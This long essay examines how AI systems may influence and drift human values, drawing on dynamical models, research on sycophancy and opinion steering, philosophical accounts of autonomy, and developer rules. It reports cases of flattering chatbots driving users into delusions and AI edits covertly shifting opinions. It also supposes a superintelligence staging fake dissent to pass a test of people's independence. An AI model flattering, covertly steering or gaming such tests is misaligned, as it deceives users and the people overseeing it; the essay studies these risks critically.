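Dearnaley argues that a system as complicated as humanity and its superintelligence could behave in very different ways, depending on details of how each affects the other. It could be stable, run away in one direction until something stopped it, oscillate, behave chaotically like the weather, or wander without ever meaningfully repeating itself. He isn't sure which is most likely, though he thinks stability is rare in very complex systems of this kind.

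A single rule can produce all of these except chaos. Let *x* be the distance of a society's values from some reference point, and let *g* be the factor by which one round of mutual influence multiplies that distance:

next *x* = *g* · *x* + a random push

| Value of *g* | What happens to the society's values |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | Stable: the effect of each push fades |
| Above 1 | Runaway: every departure grows |
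| −1 | Oscillating: values swing from one side to the other and back |
| 1 | Wandering: the effect of each push stays for good |

In the extension above, *g* is exactly 1 at every setting because the rules only close gaps between quantities inside the circle. Chaos requires a more complicated rule, in which the effect of a round of influence depends on the society's current state.

As an example of runaway change, suppose Anna expresses a view, her assistant repeats it 20 percent more strongly, and she adopts the stronger version. After ten rounds, her view is about six times as strong as when she started. Something like this seems to happen with false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires, and finds that a flattering chatbot can still lead that user into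 a delusion. Warning the user about the flattery reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real chat logs, in which 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages summarised what the user had said. Neither paper shows that values escalate in the same way.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models how AI use affects people's ability to reason about new problems and their accumulated knowledge. Reasoning normally helps people build up knowledge. If reliance on AI meant that knowledge in turn weakened reasoning, the two could rise and fall in an endless cycle. With other parameter values, the healthy steady state disappears. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human thinking, the quality of written data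 and the capability of AI models. This system can grow, settle or degenerate, depending largely on how much thinking people hand over to AI. Neither team fitted its equations to data on people, so the results show what could happen but not which outcome to expect.

A stable outcome can still reflect the AI's influence. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while keeping their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modelled a network in which people read edited posts, adjust their own opinions and write new posts, which the AI edits again. In this model, the AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" that influences everyone and whose own opinion stays fixed.

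Suppose average support for some policy is 40 out of 100, and each AI edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 60. The first round of edits shifts the average post by 2 points. If people give 10 percent weight to their original opinion and the rest to what they read, the average opinion eventually settles about 9.5 points higher than it would without the AI. This calculation assumes everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced. In simulations based on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the AI's initial bias.

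Those simulations also show how two kinds of behaviour on Dearnaley's list can occur together. In some of them, individual users' opinions may keep changing while the population's average settles, so someone could forecast the average without being able to forecast any one user's opinion. An AI estimating its effect on a society might then need only the average. But Tsirtsis and colleagues could compare their network with the same network without AI because they had simulated both. Their users' original opinions also stayed fixed and kept pulling them back. If people's original opinions changed too, the average might have nothing to keep it steady.

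### Whether people's views become more alike

Feedback can also make a whole population agree on something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. Alternative views would gradually disappear, and new evidence would no longer change anyone's mind.

One formal model has an AI and a number of people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Everyone keeps making imperfect observations and reporting an overall belief to the AI. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which people treat as independent evidence. But the result is partly based on what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own observations twice. When they report their updated beliefs, the AI counts those observations again.

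Whether this matters depends on trust. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI. The group settles on a false belief if

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, that happens when both weights are above 0.1. Old evidence counts for more each time it goes round the loop. Its influence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a constant rate, so the group becomes more and more certain of whatever its early observations happened to suggest. In terms of the table above, confidence runs away, which stops the belief itself from moving.

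Even with hundreds of millions of users, a chatbot might not meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, and if the AI did the same, the product might stay below 1. The model also assumes that nobody realises where the AI's opinions come from. And it concerns a question with a correct answer, which a question about what to value may not have.

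The researchers next simulated the process in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with differing views on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale, even when they started out balanced. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence from the world that could contradict it.

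For evidence about real people, they analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4. Contrary to the hypothesis, it rose among those using the older GPT-3.5.

They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the loop is real, a version trained on more recent human data should speed up the loss of variety. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates, though some other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed towards a loss after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

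Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The evidence covers only three dates, and other things may have changed at about the same time. The measure also records which subjects people raise with a chatbot, and someone who stops asking it about religion may still hold the same religious beliefs. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, and the researchers suggest one in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's answers for some users.

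In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that people and AI systems influence each other. They treat the world and a person's preferences and beliefs as a single state. The next state depends on the current one, what the AI does and how designers have set up the interaction. They call preventing AI systems from influencing preferences "an implausible goal" and would instead limit how the influence works. Their framework is a sketch that they have not tested on data or in a simulation.

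One of Kanwal and Tran's limits requires that a person's final preferences not lead her to reject the path that produced them. In the extension above, Anna would pass this test whether she finished at 3, 5 or 10, since in each case her values would suit the life she had. Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far an AI may shift someone's preferences. To enforce that limit, somebody would have to work out how much of Anna's movement from 3 to 5 was due to the AI and how much to her own experience, even though by then her experience came from farms that the AI was running.

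## What self-determination over value change would require

We may never know how much of Anna's movement from 3 to 5 came from the AI, but people could still judge the process that led her there. Likewise, when a friend comes back from a retreat with new convictions, we want to know what happened there, whatever we think of the convictions.

Nora Ammann's account of legitimate value change starts from two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring and dozes off at a concert a friend takes him to. Still, he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa doesn't like jazz either, but she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs on its members, and she comes to love jazz too.

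Ammann expects most people to want to prevent what happened to Elsa and to leave Daniel alone. Their reason can't be that loving jazz is good or bad, since Elsa and Daniel both end up loving it. Ammann concludes that the legitimacy of a value change depends on the process that produced it. Political philosophers use the word similarly when they ask how a government gained its power, whatever they think of its laws.

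She suggests judging a process by how far the person going through it determined it and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then wore away her ability to leave. Finley falls somewhere in between. A recommender system shows Finley a lot of videos about jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Finley never had Daniel's suspicion that there was something to discover, and the system mainly served its owner's profits, but nobody forced Finley to keep watching. Anna's case looks more like Finley's than Daniel's or Elsa's.

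Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point. An AI that followed it would have to know whether Anna could have stopped what was happening to her. It would not have to simulate thirty years of a society that never existed, because the criterion doesn't depend on what anyone would have valued without the AI.

An AI that keeps people's values from changing also fails the criterion. Ammann argues that a society which stopped its members from taking up pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if it left their present values untouched. She borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. An AI could damage that ability without anyone intending it. In one of her examples, George asks an assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant picks whatever best fits the values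 George already has, he never tries the hobby that would have given him new ones.

### Endorsement, history and aspiration

"Self-determined" is a vague word, and philosophers have tried to say more exactly when a desire is a person's own. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in a 1971 essay that people have desires about their desires. An addict, for example, may hate his craving or be delighted with it. If Anna craves sugar but wishes she didn't, then on Frankfurt's account an assistant that helps her lose the craving is on her side, because she identifies with the wish, not the craving.

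Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how a person came to have the desires she identifies with. This makes his account easy to apply, but it can't distinguish between Ammann's two jazz lovers. By now Elsa is proud of loving jazz and wouldn't want to stop, so she meets Frankfurt's standard as easily as Daniel does.

John Christman's 1991 account adds a condition about history. A desire is a person's own if she paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it had she paid attention. Her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception, and whatever produced the desire must not have disabled that reflection. Elsa fails this condition because the drugs and the pressure disabled her ability to reflect. To test Anna, someone could show her a full record of the lentil dinners and the conversations about farming. Her vegetarianism is probably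 her own if she doesn't mind what she sees, and probably isn't if she feels that the assistant tricked her.

Christman's condition again depends on a counterfactual, namely how one person would react to the truth about her own past. This is far narrower than Dearnaley's counterfactual of a society without AI, and researchers could often test it by telling her the truth and observing her reaction.

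Frankfurt and Christman both describe someone judging a desire she already has. Agnes Callard's 2018 book on aspiration considers people who don't have the desire yet. Daniel can't explain what is good about jazz because he can't yet hear what is good about it. He acts on what Callard calls *proleptic* reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of something he expects to understand better later. The love of jazz is his because he worked to acquire it and corrected himself along the way. This is the best account of Daniel, and Ammann draws on it to explain his case. It fits Anna badly, since she never set out to care about animals. If aspiration were the only legitimate way for values to change, most of the influence that friends and books have on our values would be illegitimate.

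| Account | What makes a value one's own | Elsa's love of jazz | Anna's vegetarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Wanting to have it | Passes | Passes |
| Christman | Not resisting how it came about, on reflection | Fails | Depends on her reaction to the record |
| Callard | Having worked towards it | Fails | Not a case of aspiration |
| Ammann | Directing the process and being able to stop it | Fails | Passes in part |

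### A standard that the AI helped to form

Suppose Anna reads the record in July and isn't bothered by it. She may have learned from six months of conversation with the assistant that it means well and that there is nothing wrong with changing one's mind over dinner. If so, the assistant is partly responsible for her reaction. Asking whether she endorses the standard she used to judge the record doesn't help, because the assistant may have influenced that standard too.

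Her feeling of being in charge is poor evidence too. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) reviews research on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. Experimenters can give people this feeling falsely by priming them beforehand, and people sometimes claim actions they never took. Mitelut and colleagues fear that an AI could take over real control of people's lives while leaving the feeling intact.

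One reply is that nobody has a standard that other people didn't help to form. Clara's parents and school, as well as an AI, taught her to judge arguments. If a change in values were legitimate only when the judgement behind it was free of all influence, no such change in history would have been legitimate. Christman's condition avoids this result because it rules out influences that disable reflection but allows those that merely shape it. For example, someone who went to a church school may use the logic she learned there to reject the church's teachings.

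That suggests a rough test. If the AI leaves people able to reflect, some of those who grew up with it should come to reject what it told them. If hardly any of Clara's neighbours had disagreed with it about anything important in thirty years, we should suspect that they no longer could. But the test could be wrong either way. People might agree because the AI was usually right, and a superintelligence that knew of the test could arrange enough dissent to reassure them. An aligned one wouldn't want to, but people couldn't tell from the test whether theirs was aligned.

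So endorsement is worth more when it comes from people whose judgement the AI had little part in forming. As long as such people exist, they could read Anna's record too. Their reaction wouldn't overrule hers, but if she was unconcerned and most of them were horrified, someone should find out why they disagree.

### Asking to be changed

Patients ask therapists to rid them of fears, and students ask teachers to show them what is good in books they don't yet like. An AI that refused such requests in order to avoid influencing people would fail them, since they want to change. It is less clear how much influence a request permits.

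A patient can give informed consent to an operation because a surgeon can explain roughly what it will do. Daniel can't give that kind of consent to loving jazz, because he doesn't understand what he would be getting. He can, however, agree to a process that he remains free to leave.

Suppose an AI offered someone a pill that would make him love jazz by morning. If he wants it and knows how it works, he seems to meet both Frankfurt's and Christman's conditions for autonomy. But if he spent several weeks listening to jazz instead, he could stop at any concert, and he might find out that he prefers the blues. With the pill, he decides only once, when he knows least about jazz. Few people would object strongly to the jazz pill, but many would object to one that removed a religious faith, probably because such a change needs more than one chance to say no.

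Some people want to lose the chance to say no. Gamblers ask casinos to ban them, knowing that they will later want to come in. Ammann's criterion counts against such a ban because the gambler can't reverse it, even though asking for it may be a highly self-determined choice. Ammann accepts that her criterion would forbid some good changes, and that it would generally forbid pressing a button that made everybody on Earth peaceful. She thinks that giving up the requirement would risk much worse. For the gambler, a compromise might be to let her bind herself only after she has asked several times over a few months.

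An assistant can also influence the requests it receives. If it had mentioned in February that it could help people lose their taste for sugar, Anna's request in March would look less like her own idea. Forbidding the remark would be absurd, since she couldn't ask for help she didn't know existed. But a superintelligence could probably predict which remarks would lead to which requests, so requiring it to wait for a request would restrain it very little.

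Children can't make the request, because somebody has to give a child like Clara's a first set of values before the child can have a view about them. Ammann names parenting and education as cases she has yet to test her account against. They matter a good deal here because an AI that helps to bring up children shapes the judgement they will later use to assess it.

### A hundred small steps

Suppose Anna has 100 commitments and replaces them one at a time, every few months, until none of the originals is left. Each version of her shares 99 commitments with the one before it, but after *k* replacements she shares only 100 − *k* with the person she was at the start.

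Suppose also that at every stage she would accept any change that kept at least 90 of her present commitments. She would then approve each step, and even ten steps at once, but at the start she would have rejected all the steps taken together. So a person can approve every step of a change in her values without approving the whole change.

Real values wouldn't change in such an orderly way. If each step replaced a commitment at random, including ones that were themselves new, then about 37 of the original 100 would survive 100 steps:

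100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37

It would take about 460 steps before she could expect to have fewer than one commitment left. She might never lose some commitments, such as wanting her daughter to live. The example still describes the drift Dearnaley fears.

An AI could also influence this process. Suppose Anna would accept either of two replacements for each of her 100 commitments. She could then end up with any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different sets of values, having approved every step. Whoever decides which replacements she hears about is choosing among those sets. Step-by-step consent therefore lets her veto each change but gives her very little control over which values she ends up with.

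She could be asked about the whole series of changes before it begins, and her objection would be a reason to examine them more closely, but it couldn't settle whether they should happen. In January she would have refused to give up the Sunday roasts that she doesn't miss in July. If such refusals were final, no one could ever outgrow their starting values. Most Europeans in 1700 would have rejected religious toleration on the scale that their descendants take for granted.

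Another remedy is to compare people with their recent selves. Suppose a rule required Anna to share at least 95 commitments with the person she was ten steps earlier. She could then replace at most five in any ten steps, so changing everything would take about 200 steps instead of 100. The rule would limit how fast she changes but not how far. It might still be worth having, because slower change leaves more time for someone to notice and object.

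### Neutral aims and unavoidable defaults

To take no part in choosing Anna's direction, an AI would need a neutral way to decide what she hears about. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral in this sense. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) quotes John Rawls's formula that the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine (a view of life and of right and wrong) over another. This is neutrality of aim; Rawls thought neutrality of effect was out of reach, because any set of institutions helps some ways of life attract followers and lets others fade. Joseph Raz cared less about neutrality as an ideal and argued that governments should help people live well, but he observed that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

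Fisher and colleagues apply this to politics in AI systems. They argue that perfect neutrality is impossible because valuing neutrality already means valuing tolerance, a moderate view is itself a political position, and doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is stronger. They add that no one can fully check for neutrality, since outcomes are uncertain and a decision-maker's real intentions are hard to see. Hidden intentions would be less of an obstacle with an AI whose objective people can read, though present systems don't have objectives that simple.

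They concede that a weaker kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the *justification* for a decision must not assume that one way of living is better than another. The assistant could meet that standard by choosing Anna's dinners for cost and nutrition alone. But if two plans tie on both, it still has to choose one and has no permitted reason for preferring either.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the same observation about school cafeterias. The food has to go in some order, and children take more of whatever they see first. They argued that since every arrangement influences what children take, the person in charge might as well choose the one that does the children the most good, provided that every food stays available. They call such an arrangement a nudge.

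Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that although some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that deliberately exploiting their weaknesses is harmless. When someone exploits those weaknesses to get the choice he prefers, people's choices reflect his will more and their own less, even if he means well. Rational persuasion is different because it works through people's own judgement.

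This reply seems right about cafeterias, where most arrangements come about by accident. It is harder to apply to a superintelligence, which could foresee what each arrangement would do. The assistant could let Anna choose the rule for ordering dishes, or it could put them in random order. A random order gives her no more say, but the effects of many random orders partly cancel out. Always favoring lentils would push her the same way every evening.

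Fisher and colleagues settle for approximations and describe eight. Here is how each might work if Anna asked whether it is wrong to eat animals:

| Approximation | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | She gets no help |
| Avoidance | It tells her how many people are vegetarians | The figure may look like an endorsement of what most people do |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
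| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer can influence her despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer | The answer ignores her circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | It leans the way she already leans | It reinforces the views she has |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes the system's leanings | She may know about the leanings and still follow them |
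| Neutrality through diversity | She can consult many AIs with different leanings | She may find the contradictions confusing |

Reflective neutrality sounds the most respectful of Anna, but in Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant that mirrors people in this way holds them back. Neutrality through diversity is the only one of the eight approaches that doesn't depend on any single system being fair. However, it requires AIs that differ from one another, and Fisher and colleagues report that most models at the time leaned the same way politically.

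They also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21 percent. These figures are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and two people who checked a small sample agreed with it about three-quarters of the time.

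### What an AI could do

Even if the AI can't be neutral, some safeguards would help, such as telling people how it has influenced them. In the experiments on persuasion, warnings protected people against open argument but did little against slanted writing suggestions, so a general notice that the assistant may affect Anna's views probably wouldn't achieve much. A yearly account would be more useful. It could cover which of her commitments had changed since January, what the assistant had said about each and where it expected her to be in ten years. This would help her notice change that builds up over the hundred steps, which she would miss if she compared herself only with the person she was last month. But the assistant would be writing the account, and a superintelligence could presumably make any change look sensible.

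Presenting rival views has a similar weakness. If Anna heard the cases for and against eating meat from the same assistant, it could make either one persuade her. It would be safer for the assistant to introduce her to a livestock farmer and a vegan, who would each argue their own side in earnest. Separately built AIs might also work if their developers had not trained them to agree.

An assistant could also keep quiet about values until someone asks. That would rule out lectures over dinner, but the lentils could still influence someone's values. As a general rule, it would also fail people like Daniel, who needed a friend to drag him to a concert he hadn't asked to attend. Perhaps the friend is a better model, because she took him once and then let him decide whether to go again.

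Keeping changes reversible directly addresses Ammann's criterion, but "reversible" can mean several things. Anna can start eating meat again tomorrow, but she can't unlearn what she knows about slaughterhouses, and few people would want an AI to make her forget it. Reversibility helps less when a change also removes the wish to reverse it. In July Anna could go back but has no reason to, so reversibility protects her only against changes she comes to regret.

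She would be better protected if other people kept the old way of life going. If her father still cooks a roast on Sundays, she can visit and be tempted. If the AI has helped the whole country give up meat, with everyone's approval, the butchers will have closed and nobody will remember the recipes. She could still legally reverse her choice, but doing so would be very hard. An AI that cared about this would pay attention to variety among people as well as to each person's freedom. That would sometimes conflict with giving each person what they want. For example, the last butcher may want to retire.

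Whether a change to the body can be reversed depends on how it is engineered. An appetite drug wears off, but the embryo edit Clara is considering would be permanent. A cautious AI could first develop temporary versions of a change and let people live with them for a while, but an embryo can't try out an edit this way.

### What developers tell their systems

AI companies already write rules about influencing people. Anthropic, for example, announced its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution*, the announcement, describes the document as a crucial part of training and warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. The constitution is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only indirect evidence of how Claude behaves.

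In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. They describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency, which is close to Hausman and Welch's complaint about nudges. Their account of deception refers to false beliefs that people "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Christman's condition on desires works in much the same way.

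They also let people rely on Claude in ways that those people "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The standard is sensible for code, but applying it to values raises the difficulty with Anna's shrug, because years of reliance may change what she would endorse.

Askell and Carlsmith write that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. They want Claude to be wary of promoting its views and to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves, without making everyone think alike. Claude may still share its views and call some claims false. Companies that build products on Claude can switch off some defaults. For example, a company with an app for practising debates can switch off balanced treatment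 of controversial topics.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says this is because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier edition, adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier edition also ruled out steering by selective emphasis and barred developers from presenting an AI as neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda.

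OpenAI and Anthropic agree that an AI shouldn't manipulate people, but they differ on how much to leave to the AI's judgement. An AI that pursued its own idea of humanity's good might decide that Anna would be better off as a vegetarian, and OpenAI's approach is meant to keep that from being a reason to influence her. More then depends on the people giving instructions, whose values the AI may be changing. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement about what a person would want on reflection. Claude could then notice a change that Anna will regret, but its idea of her better self would also have some influence on who she becomes.

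A model could follow either company's rules in every reply and still take part in all hundred of Anna's steps, because those rules permit an honest argument that leads her to replace one commitment.

### Making agency a separate objective

Mitelut and colleagues think that rules about honesty and good intentions will never be enough. They argue that an AI that only tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to narrow those intentions, because people with simple and predictable goals are easier to satisfy. An AI could do this without lying, coercing anyone or seeking power. They therefore want the AI's objective to include a separate term for human agency, meaning people's future ability to choose among worthwhile goals and achieve them.

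They define a person's agency at time *t* as

*F*ₜ = Σ *f*(*g*ᵢ,ₜ)

Here the *g*ᵢ are the goals open to her, and *f* scores each one by how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to reach it. The AI then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*E*(*a*) + *K*(*F*ₜ, *a*)

*E* is how well the AI expects her to receive the action, given what she intends. *K* adds up the scores that everyone's goals will have after the action. It multiplies the score of any goal that gets worse by a separate weight, ζ, so that a large gain in one goal can't make up for the loss of another.

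This formula doesn't quite work as intended, because the weight ζ adds no penalty when a goal is lost completely. Suppose Anna's Sunday roasts with her father score 5. If an action lowers the score to 4 and ζ is 0.5, the roasts contribute 2 instead of 4. But if the action ends the roasts, their score is 0, and multiplying by ζ leaves it at 0. A negative ζ is worse. At −3, the damaged roasts would contribute −12 and the abolished ones 0, so the AI would do better to end them. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the drop in score would fix this, and the proposal doesn't depend on the exact formula.

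Their simulations illustrate how agency might shrink. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. When the person's values drift at random, they keep choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it believes the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps a single option displaces the others.

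Such a small push can decide the outcome because it always goes in the same direction. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value is typically about 100 from where it began, while 10,000 consistent pushes of 0.005 move it 50. The AI's recommendations also reinforce themselves, since the AI is more likely to recommend an option that has already gained value.

Freezing the AI's picture of the person's values at the start slowed this process but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could move any option's value did preserve the choices, a result the researchers themselves call trivial. The simulation shows that a tiny influence can be enough if recommending something makes it more attractive. The researchers assumed that it does, but the size of this effect in real life is unknown, as is the size of the pull in Tomašev and colleagues' model.

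Protecting agency can also conflict with self-determination. When Daniel spends his evenings on jazz, he gives up other ways to use them, and someone who marries or enters a monastery gives up much more. An AI that tried to keep every option open would have reason to discourage all of these choices. *K* also compares Anna's goals after an action with her current goals, regardless of what caused the difference. If her vegetarian friend is about to talk her out of the roasts, the AI gains by interfering.

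Simply counting options would be no better. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can choose when to eat and when to scratch his ear. He has many choices but no real autonomy, because none of them matters. Mitelut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only goals that promote well-being, but then someone has to decide which goals those are, and the AI will have influenced whoever decides.

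They admit that working out how every action would affect everyone's future agency would take enormous resources. As a practical substitute, they suggest that an AI check its recommendations against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would then be protecting people's freedom to change with a text that has been fixed since the United Nations adopted it in 1948.

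## Using past or idealised human values as a fixed reference

An AI can't change the text of the Universal Declaration by changing the people who read it. Several proposals try to give human values as a whole a similarly fixed reference point, taken from the past, the human genome or a calculation. The AI would then keep values from straying too far from that point. Dearnaley reviews most of these proposals in his earlier post and is satisfied with none.

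| Reference point | What the AI would consult | How far values could drift |
|---|---|---|
| Values just before superintelligence | Records from the late 2020s | The AI's standard never moves |
| An average over time | What people valued over the past fifty years, say | Any distance, after a delay |
| A penalty on distance | Current values, minus a charge for distance from a starting point | Until the charge outweighs the benefit |
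| The verdict of altered histories | Simulated societies that branch off before superintelligence | As far as most of those societies would approve |
| Evolved dispositions | Current values, with inherited likings to break ties | Any distance through culture, much less through engineering |

### Records from the 2020s

As a reference, the late 2020s have a clear advantage over an imagined society without AI because they really happened. People left a huge amount of writing and video online, from which an AI could work out what they valued. The AI would also gain nothing by changing Clara, since her wishes wouldn't count.

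But people in 2028 had no more experience of children with edited memories than a society that never built AI would have, so their records would be little help with her decision, and would become less useful with every new invention. The AI would also preserve whatever was wrong with the values of the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people at the time would not have noticed.

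Dearnaley considers making the choice of reference less arbitrary by averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived. The dead would outnumber the living by about thirteen to one in that average, and most of them lived before modern science. The AI would also have to find out what people valued in places such as Ice Age North America.

### Slowing drift and limiting it

An AI could, for example, serve the average of what people valued over the past fifty years. A passing fashion would barely affect that average, but a lasting change would eventually count in full. Dearnaley objects that this only delays the problem.

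A random walk shows why. With *x* again as a society's distance from the reference point, and a random push of about 1 unit each year:

without a pull: next *x* = *x* + push, so the typical distance after *t* years is √*t*

with a pull: next *x* = (1 − *k*) *x* + push, so the typical distance levels off near 1/√(2*k*)

With nothing pulling them back toward their starting point, values are typically 100 units away from it after 10,000 years, and their fifty-year average is 99.8 units away. If averaging also halved every push from the AI, the distance would still be 50 units and growing. A pull that undoes 1 percent of the distance each year keeps the typical distance at about 7 units indefinitely.

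However, the pull resists well-founded changes in values as strongly as fads. If people had a good reason to move 0.2 units a year in one direction, the pull would still stop them at 0.2/0.01 = 20 units, even if that reason justified moving much further.

Dearnaley suggests measuring distance by the share of ethical questions, weighted by importance, on which two sets of values give different answers. The AI's score would then be roughly

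how well it satisfies current values − λ × distance from the reference

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose Clara's generation differs from people in 2028 on 30 of 100 equally important questions. The AI satisfies her generation to a level of 90, and λ is 100, so it scores 90 − 30 = 60. If it could talk people back into the old answers on 20 of those questions and keep them just as satisfied, it would score 80. The penalty therefore gives the AI an incentive to influence people, much as the starting-state baseline gave Anna's assistant a reason to make her eat meat again.

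A designer could forbid the persuasion and have the AI serve a mixture of old and new values. Clara would then keep her own values but live in a world partly arranged to suit people who had died. Either way, somebody has to choose how strong the anchor should be. Dearnaley has no method for choosing, because testing a given strength would mean simulating how future societies develop alongside superintelligences.

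The altered histories are a more flexible reference, since the simulated societies could respond to new technology. The AI also couldn't change those societies' verdict by persuading Clara. But Dearnaley worries that the societies would drift too far apart to give useful guidance. He thinks they may need a weak pull towards one another, and someone would have to choose its strength too.

### Anchoring to evolved dispositions

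Dearnaley tentatively proposes *evolved-values learning*, in which the AI would serve the current values of an evolved, intelligent species and use that species' inherited likings to break ties. If two futures suited everyone equally well, it would pick the one with more of what humans instinctively enjoy, such as happy children, kittens and gardens. This would give the AI at least some guidance on the choices that value learning leaves open.

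He would have the AI accept changes that genetic engineers made to human values, as long as the new humans could survive somewhere with Stone Age technology at least as well as a species that had evolved to live there. Values that came from brain implants would practically never count. He argues that evolved values have moral weight because they roughly track what a creature needs to survive, whereas a designer could make an engineered value anything at all. People who could live without machines could also rebuild after a catastrophe.

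Dearnaley tries the rule on two cases. In one, he supposes for the sake of argument that psychopathy is mostly genetic and affects 2 to 4 percent of people, and that parents edit it out of their children. A few psychopaths can do well among trusting people, so the trait could return in a band of hunter-gatherers. The edit therefore fails the test, and the AI must go on considering what psychopaths would have wanted after none are left, which Dearnaley calls inconvenient.

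In the other, engineers alter the human capacity to dehumanise enemies so that it switches on only against groups that have already dehumanised others. People with the alteration could still defend themselves against people without it, so this change would count. Clara's choice is simpler, because a better memory wouldn't in itself change what her child values.

The proposal does much less to stop an AI from changing values through culture. Societies with very different values, including ones that kept slaves, have had much the same genome. An AI could take Anna through all hundred of her steps by conversation alone. The inherited likings wouldn't prevent this, because they only break ties left by current values, and there would be no tie if the AI had already talked everyone out of caring about gardens. Dearnaley separately gives less weight to values that result from damage, such as addiction,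 trauma or lies. This excludes the crudest methods but not gentle, honest persuasion.

To serve people with disqualified edits, the AI would also have to work out what they would value if they still had an evolved genome. That is a smaller task than simulating a society without AI, but the AI would still have to account for the different friendships and experiences these people would have had without the edits.

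I know of no reason to think that values are good because they help a band of hunter-gatherers survive. That standard might favour cruelty to outsiders over universal kindness. Using any fixed value as a target is also risky. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that the harder a system tries to maximise one value, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes. Dearnaley acknowledges this danger, remarking that nobody wants an AI to make owning kittens compulsory.

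### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI could use what people would value if they were better informed, instead of what they once valued. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed. He describes three ways in which a prediction can be a poor guide:

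- *Spread*: the person could end up wanting any of several things.
- *Muddle*: the predicted wishes contradict one another.
- *Distance*: the wish would be hard to explain to the person as she is now.

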